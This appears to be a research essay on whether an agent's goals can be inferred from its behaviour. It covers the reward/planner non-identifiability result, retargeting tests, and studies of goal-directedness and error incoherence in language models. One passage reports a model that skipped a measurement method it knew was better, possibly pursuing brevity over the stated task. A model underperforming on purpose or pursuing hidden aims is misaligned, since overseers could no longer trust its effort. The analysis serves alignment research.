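A commenter on mattmacdermott's post doubted that an imperfect reasoner can have a utility function, and wanted to compare "dumb" agents with "smart" ones, not only agents with worse or better priors. The commenter suggested that if a dumb agent fails to gain some utility in a way that we can work out but it can't, we should perhaps conclude that it isn't maximising that utility at all. If we still want to say that its algorithm maximises utility imperfectly, the commenter argued, at some point we have to specify what kind of algorithm we mean. Otherwise the description fits any algorithm, including one that always picks X0.

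The commenter mentioned that Yudkowsky avoids this difficulty by claiming only that a superintelligence would be efficient relative to us, meaning that we couldn't find a systematic way to improve on its choices. This doesn't help with weak agents, because we can improve on their choices. Using this standard would also make an agent's goal depend on the observer. An observer who also can't find X6 or X7 would see no mistake in the limited agent's choice of X5 and would count the agent as a maximiser of the shared utility, while a better-informed observer wouldn't.

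An agent can miss an improvement and still have the goal, since even the best program for a slow machine will miss some. But this only supports the claim that the weak agent might share the strong agent's goal, and we still need a reason to believe that it does.

### Splitting behaviour into a goal and a method

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that an agent's behaviour can't supply this reason by itself. They divide an agent into a reward function $R$, which plays the part of a utility function, and a planner $p$, which is any rule for turning reward functions into policies. The planner contains all of the agent's skill, mistakes and biases. A pair fits the agent if applying the planner to the reward function gives the agent's actual policy $\pi$:

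$$p(R)=\pi$$

They assume that the observer already knows what the agent would do in every situation, so further observation can't help. Even then, every reward function fits, because we can always pair it with a planner that ignores the reward function and follows $\pi$. For the limited agent, the pairs that fit include these five:

| What the agent wants | How it chooses |
|---|---|
| The shared utility | Takes the best of the first six options |
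| Minus the shared utility | Takes the worst of the first six options |
| 1 for X5, 0 for anything else | Takes the best of all eight options |
| −1 for X5, 0 for anything else | Takes the worst of all eight options |
| Nothing, since every outcome is worth 0 | Takes X5 regardless of what it wants |

We would usually solve a problem like this with Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, $K$, the length of the shortest program. The last three pairs in the table turn out to be almost as simple as any pair can be. To see why, take any planner and reward function that fit the agent. Applying one to the other produces the policy, so a program for the policy needs to be only slightly longer than a program for the pair. Once we have the policy, a few more instructions turn it into a reward function that pays 1 for whatever the policy does, or into a planner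 that follows the policy and ignores rewards. So for every pair $(p,R)$ that fits,

$$K(\text{degenerate pair})\ \le\ K(p,R)+c$$

where $c$ is the length of those extra instructions. The correct pair can therefore be simpler than these degenerate ones by at most $c$ bits.

The second pair in the table poses a separate problem. We obtain it from the first by reversing the sign of the reward function and making the planner seek the worst outcome instead of the best, so the two pairs differ in complexity by at most a similar constant. Simplicity therefore barely distinguishes an agent that pursues a goal badly from one that pursues the opposite goal badly. MEG has the same symmetry unless we add a sign to it.

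The proof assumes a "reasonable" programming language, in which steps such as reversing a sign or finding a maximum can be written as short programs. Without this assumption, we could choose a language that favours the correct pair, much as a contrived reference machine can favour any chosen environment.

Armstrong and Mindermann go further and conjecture that the correct pair for a human is much more complex than the degenerate ones. One reason they give is that human biases are detailed. In an experiment they cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A correct planner has to include the size of every such effect. People also disagree about what is rational, and some change their minds after hearing an argument, so the policy alone may not determine which description we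 would accept. These reasons are plausible but don't prove the conjecture, and the sign problem doesn't depend on them.

The paper is mainly about AI systems that try to learn what people want by watching them. If such a system can't rule out any reward function, then whatever it does, some reward function that fits the person's behaviour would make its loss at least half the largest possible.

### Whether simplicity can still help

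One reply is that a constant number of bits can matter a lot. If reversing both signs takes 10 bits, a simplicity prior favours the first pair in the table over the second by about 1,000 to 1. But this number depends on the language. In a language whose basic operation is finding a minimum, the second pair could be shorter.

Another reply is that the argument proves too much, because it also applies to physics. Physicists divide the history of the world into laws and initial conditions, but there are also degenerate divisions, such as a single "law" that lists everything that ever happens. By the same reasoning, this division is nearly as simple as the correct one. But the list is short only when compressed, and the best way to compress it is to use the real laws, so we could find the laws by reading the shortest program that generates the list.

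Goals might be discoverable in the same way. Suppose someone shuffles the eight utilities among eight buttons before each choice, and the limited agent always takes the best of the first six buttons. There are 40,320 ways to arrange the utilities, so listing the agent's choice for each arrangement would take about 100,000 bits. A program that compares the first six utilities and takes the largest would be tiny. Even the planner that supposedly has no goal would have to contain this comparison to be short.

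This reply is convincing for an agent that contains a search. But the shortest program that predicts a person might simulate neurons, with no part identifiable as the person's goal. Reading the shortest program also doesn't settle the sign of the goal, since taking the largest of six numbers is the same as reversing their signs and taking the smallest.

*Adaptation Executors and the Telos Margin* turns the comparison into a criterion by comparing the length of a direct description of an agent's behaviour with the length of a utility function that the agent optimises. The utility function need be at most a constant longer than the description, because it can simply reward the described behaviour, but it can be far shorter. If it is much shorter, that is good evidence that describing the agent in terms of goals is worthwhile. However, the criterion requires a utility function that the agent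 truly optimises. For the limited agent, that function has to exclude the last two buttons, so it differs from the strong agent's.

Kosoy's goal-directed intelligence doesn't require the agent to be optimal. It subtracts the complexity of the goal from the cost of the cheapest program that does at least as well as the agent. Suppose that describing the shared utility takes 20 bits, a search procedure takes 35 bits, and restricting either of them to the first six buttons takes 5 bits. If we ignore running time and keep the prior fixed, three candidate goals for the limited agent score as follows:

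| Goal | Complexity of the goal | Cheapest program that does as well | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| The shared utility | 20 | 55 | 35 |
| Whatever the agent does | 60 | 60 | 0 |
| The shared utility, but only on the first six buttons | 25 | 60 | 35 |

The measure rules out the made-up goal, as Kosoy intended, but it gives the same score to the shared utility and to a version that ignores the last two buttons. The 5 bits that describe the restriction must be counted as part of either the agent's goal or its search, and the measure doesn't determine which.

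Armstrong and Mindermann consider two other ways to make a preference for simplicity work. Penalising slow programs doesn't help, because the planner with no goal runs about as fast as the policy itself. Requiring the planner and the reward function to be about equally complex would exclude the degenerate pairs in the table, but not a pair that uses one of them in half of all situations and another in the rest.

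Restricting the permitted goals is no better if we choose the wrong restriction. Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, call a policy goal-directed if we can model it well as nearly optimal for many sparse reward functions, which give rewards in only a few situations. They wanted a definition that is easier to compute than earlier ones, and tested it in toy environments. It isn't designed to identify an agent's goal, and restricting goals to sparse ones for that purpose would favour "reach X5", which is as sparse as a goal can be, over the shared utility, which gives a reward for seven of the eight outcomes.

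People agree about what others want, often from very little evidence. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions about which goals are likely and which mistakes are normal, and that they can't have learned these assumptions from behaviour alone. When we say that a chess beginner who loses a queen wants to win, we rely on knowing that beginners often overlook forks and that hardly anybody tries to lose a queen.

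### Agents with a slot for the goal

The 2023 commenter's own solution was to compare only retargetable agents, whose algorithms have a "slot" for the utility function. Two such agents share a goal if their slots contain the same function, even if one pursues it badly. If an agent misses an improvement, that isn't evidence that it lacks the goal, because we know which function is in its slot.

We can test whether a supposed slot controls the agent by putting the shared utility in it, then replacing that with its negative. Suppose a weak agent can reach only X2, X3, X4 and X5. If the slot controls the agent, it goes to X5 with the shared utility and to X2 with the negative. An agent built to seek X5 goes to X5 both times, because it ignores the slot.

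| Agent | Outcome for the shared utility | Outcome for its negative | Total gain over the default |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | X7 | X0 | 7 |
| Examines only the first six options | X5 | X0 | 5 |
| Reaches only X2 to X5 | X5 | X2 | 3 |
| Seeks X5 | X5 | X5 | 0 |

The last column adds the agent's gain in expected utility over the default for one goal to its gain for the other. Any default helps one goal exactly as much as it hurts the other, so it cancels out, and the total is the difference in utility between the two outcomes. An agent that ignores its slot always has a total of zero. The test also separates two kinds of weakness that looked identical when both agents chose X5.

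We can also use an agent's utility slot to find out what it believes. The commenter pointed out that an agent will report the probabilities it actually believes if its utility is the logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual outcome. We can put that utility in the limited agent's slot and ask how likely it is that X7 is reachable. If the agent reports a high probability, a mistaken prior isn't why it avoids X7.

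These tests work only if we can find the slot, we know how the agent reads what we put in it, and the swap changes nothing else. Real programs often fail the last condition. A chess program with a memorised list of good openings would keep playing them after we told it to lose, so the program would seem less retargetable than its search is.

Armstrong and Mindermann's argument still partly applies when the goal is a function placed in a slot. An algorithm that maximises the function in its slot over six of eight options behaves exactly like one that first marks down the other two options and then maximises perfectly. We can say that both have the shared goal because we put it there, but this is a decision about how to use the words. The decision is a good one for someone comparing two programs they designed, but we can't use it to work out what an agent wants if we didn't build it.

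### Agents without a slot

We can't directly see or edit a person's goal, but we can sometimes change it with an instruction. For example, we could offer the chess beginner a prize for losing and see whether they lose their queen even sooner. With animals, and with people who might not cooperate, we have to change the options available to them instead.

Suppose the limited agent can find only X0 to X5, and we remove X5. If it has the shared utility, it should move to X4. If it cares only about X5, it is indifferent among the five remaining outcomes and, choosing at random, would pick X4 one time in five. We can then remove X4, X3 and X2 in turn. An agent choosing at random would pick X4, X3, X2 and X1 in that order with probability 1/120, so this result would be strong evidence that the agent does not care only about X5.

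It would be no evidence against the goal of getting as close to X5 as possible, because that goal produces the same order. The two goals differ only about X6 and X7, and the agent can't find either. To tell which goal it has, we have to put an outcome better than X5 within its reach.

| Change | Shared utility | Only X5 matters | The closer to X5, the better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove X5 | X4 | any of the other five | X4 |
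| Put X7 within reach | X7 | X5 | X5 |

We can also answer the commenter's question about improvements that we can see and the agent can't by putting X7 within reach. If the agent takes X7 as soon as we show it, it probably chose X5 earlier because it had failed to find anything better. If it sees X7 and stays with X5, we have a reason to think that it wants something else.

Neither result is conclusive. An agent may refuse X7 out of weakness, as when a beginner rejects a winning queen sacrifice because they can't see why it wins. It may also accept X7 out of obedience, which we can check by seeing whether it accepts X1 when we recommend it in the same way. The removal test can mislead too, because an agent that wants only X5 might have a habit of trying the neighbouring option, and would then move to X4 without caring about it. Both tests assume that changing the options doesn't change the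 goal.

Passing tests without gambles shows only that the agent ranks outcomes in the same order. We have to offer it gambles to check whether it also shares the utility function. Under the shared utility function, an even chance of X5 or X2 has an expected utility of 3.5, so the agent should prefer it to a certain X3. An agent with the same ordering but a stronger dislike of bad outcomes might choose X3.

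If we can't change the options, we may be able to look inside the agent. Armstrong and Mindermann describe Alice, who is playing poker against Bob and has a hand that only one other hand could beat. Bob has been betting very confidently. Alice can fold or call, and if she calls, the better hand wins the money. She calls, and two opposite goals could explain why. She might want the money and have calculated from the cards that she will probably win, or she might want to charm Bob by losing to him and have guessed from his confidence that he will win.

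If Alice were a computer program, we could read her code to see whether she estimates her chance of winning from the cards or from Bob's behaviour, and whether she calls when that chance is high or low. But we would have to trust that a variable named "chance of winning" represents the chance of winning, and brains have no such labels. We could also watch how Alice plays when she knows Bob's hand. Armstrong and Mindermann accept that this would work in practice, but they say it would work only because we already make many assumptions about people.

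*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* combines tests of an agent's behaviour with an examination of the model's internal activity. It warns that an agent may fail consistently because it lacks the ability, not the goal, so it tests the model's basic abilities before changing its environment. Changes that left the task equally difficult didn't disrupt the agent's behaviour, but irrelevant objects that looked like goals did. The study also uses probes, simple programs trained to detect particular information in a network's internal activity, to check whether the model represents information relevant to its goal before and after it reasons. Finding this information shows that it is available to the model, but not that the model acts on it because of a goal.

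### Inability and different aims in language models

Everitt and colleagues tried to distinguish weakness from a lack of effort by comparing a language model's gain with the most that its measured abilities allow. Besides building the tallest tower, the models had to divide blocks into two towers of nearly equal height, and in some versions of this second task one action in five went wrong at random. The blocks were between 5 and 10 centimetres tall, and each measurement was typically off by 10% of the block's height. Everitt and colleagues ran each task 30 times with three, four and five blocks.

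The results show why performance alone is a poor guide to an agent's aims. No model planned and built the equal towers perfectly, but Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored very high on goal-directedness because they did about as well as their separate abilities allowed. GPT-4 and GPT-4o were nearly perfect at building a specified arrangement when that was the whole task, but they did no better than the other models on the full task, so they scored lower. In our example, Gemini and Claude resemble an agent that takes the best outcome it can reach, while the GPT models resemble one that could have reached X7 but stopped at X5.

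In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each of five blocks once. Three of the readings were above 10 centimetres, which is taller than any block could be. The model wrote that it should probably take several measurements of each block but would proceed for now, and it then built poor towers. It evidently knew a better method and didn't use it.

We still can't tell whether the model was careless about the stated goal or was pursuing another goal well. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that developers may have trained these models to keep their answers short and finish promptly, which conflicts with measuring blocks many times. A single measurement might be the best choice for a model that also wants to be brief. The models ranked in roughly the same order across the four main tasks. Everitt and colleagues take this as a sign that goal-directedness is a stable property of each model, but a stable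 preference for brevity would produce the same pattern.

The motivational prompts partly test this explanation, and they helped only somewhat. If Gemini 2.0 Flash had been brief only because it thought the user preferred brevity, telling it to "really go for it" should have helped more. A preference for brevity that training had instilled more deeply could persist despite the prompt.

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, ask a related question about failures: do they come from consistently pursuing the wrong goal, or from behaving inconsistently? They give a model the same task many times and divide its error into two parts. Bias is how far its average result is from the correct one, and variance is how much its results differ from their average. Error-incoherence is the share of the error that comes from variance:

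$$\text{error-incoherence}=\frac{\text{variance}}{\text{bias}^2+\text{variance}}$$

A score of 0 means that the model always makes the same mistake, and a score of 1 means that its mistakes cancel out on average. The researchers usually collected at least 30 answers to each question from Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, all released in 2025. The tasks included science questions, programming problems and questions about AI safety.

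Incoherence rose with the length of the model's reasoning on all these tasks. Harder questions lead to longer reasoning, so Hägele and colleagues also compared long and short answers to the same question. The longer answers were about as accurate but considerably more incoherent. Among Qwen3 models with up to 32 billion parameters, the larger ones were more coherent on easy questions, but on the hardest questions they were as incoherent as the smaller ones or more so, though this trend was noisy.

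Hägele and colleagues trained networks of different sizes to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. Larger networks came closer to the lowest point, and their bias shrank faster than their variance. The researchers infer that the networks learned the correct objective faster than they learned to pursue it reliably over many steps. They expect future AI failures to look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal.

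We can apply their formula to our example by treating X7 as the correct answer and using squared differences in utility, much as they do for the programming problems.

| Agent | Squared bias | Variance | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erratic | 2.25 | 2.25 | 0.5 |
| Limited | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Random | 12.25 | 5.25 | 0.3 |

The limited agent's error is all bias, which Hägele and colleagues associate with pursuing the wrong goal, but it would have the same score if it wanted X7 and could never find it. A student who misunderstands a formula will get the same wrong answer every time without wanting to be wrong. Variance is just as ambiguous. The erratic agent's score of 0.5 suggests that it is partly incoherent, but an agent that is indifferent between X4 and X7, and wants nothing else, would behave the same way. The random agent has no goal but appears more coherent than the erratic one,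 because its average result is so far from X7.

The division into bias and variance therefore helps predict whether a failure will happen again, but it can't show whether the agent was trying to do something else. The study is also limited by its tasks, which needed to have a clearly correct answer. Hägele and colleagues believe that the models' training objectives matched what people wanted on these tasks, and they warn that where the two don't match, bias could come to dominate the errors as models improve.
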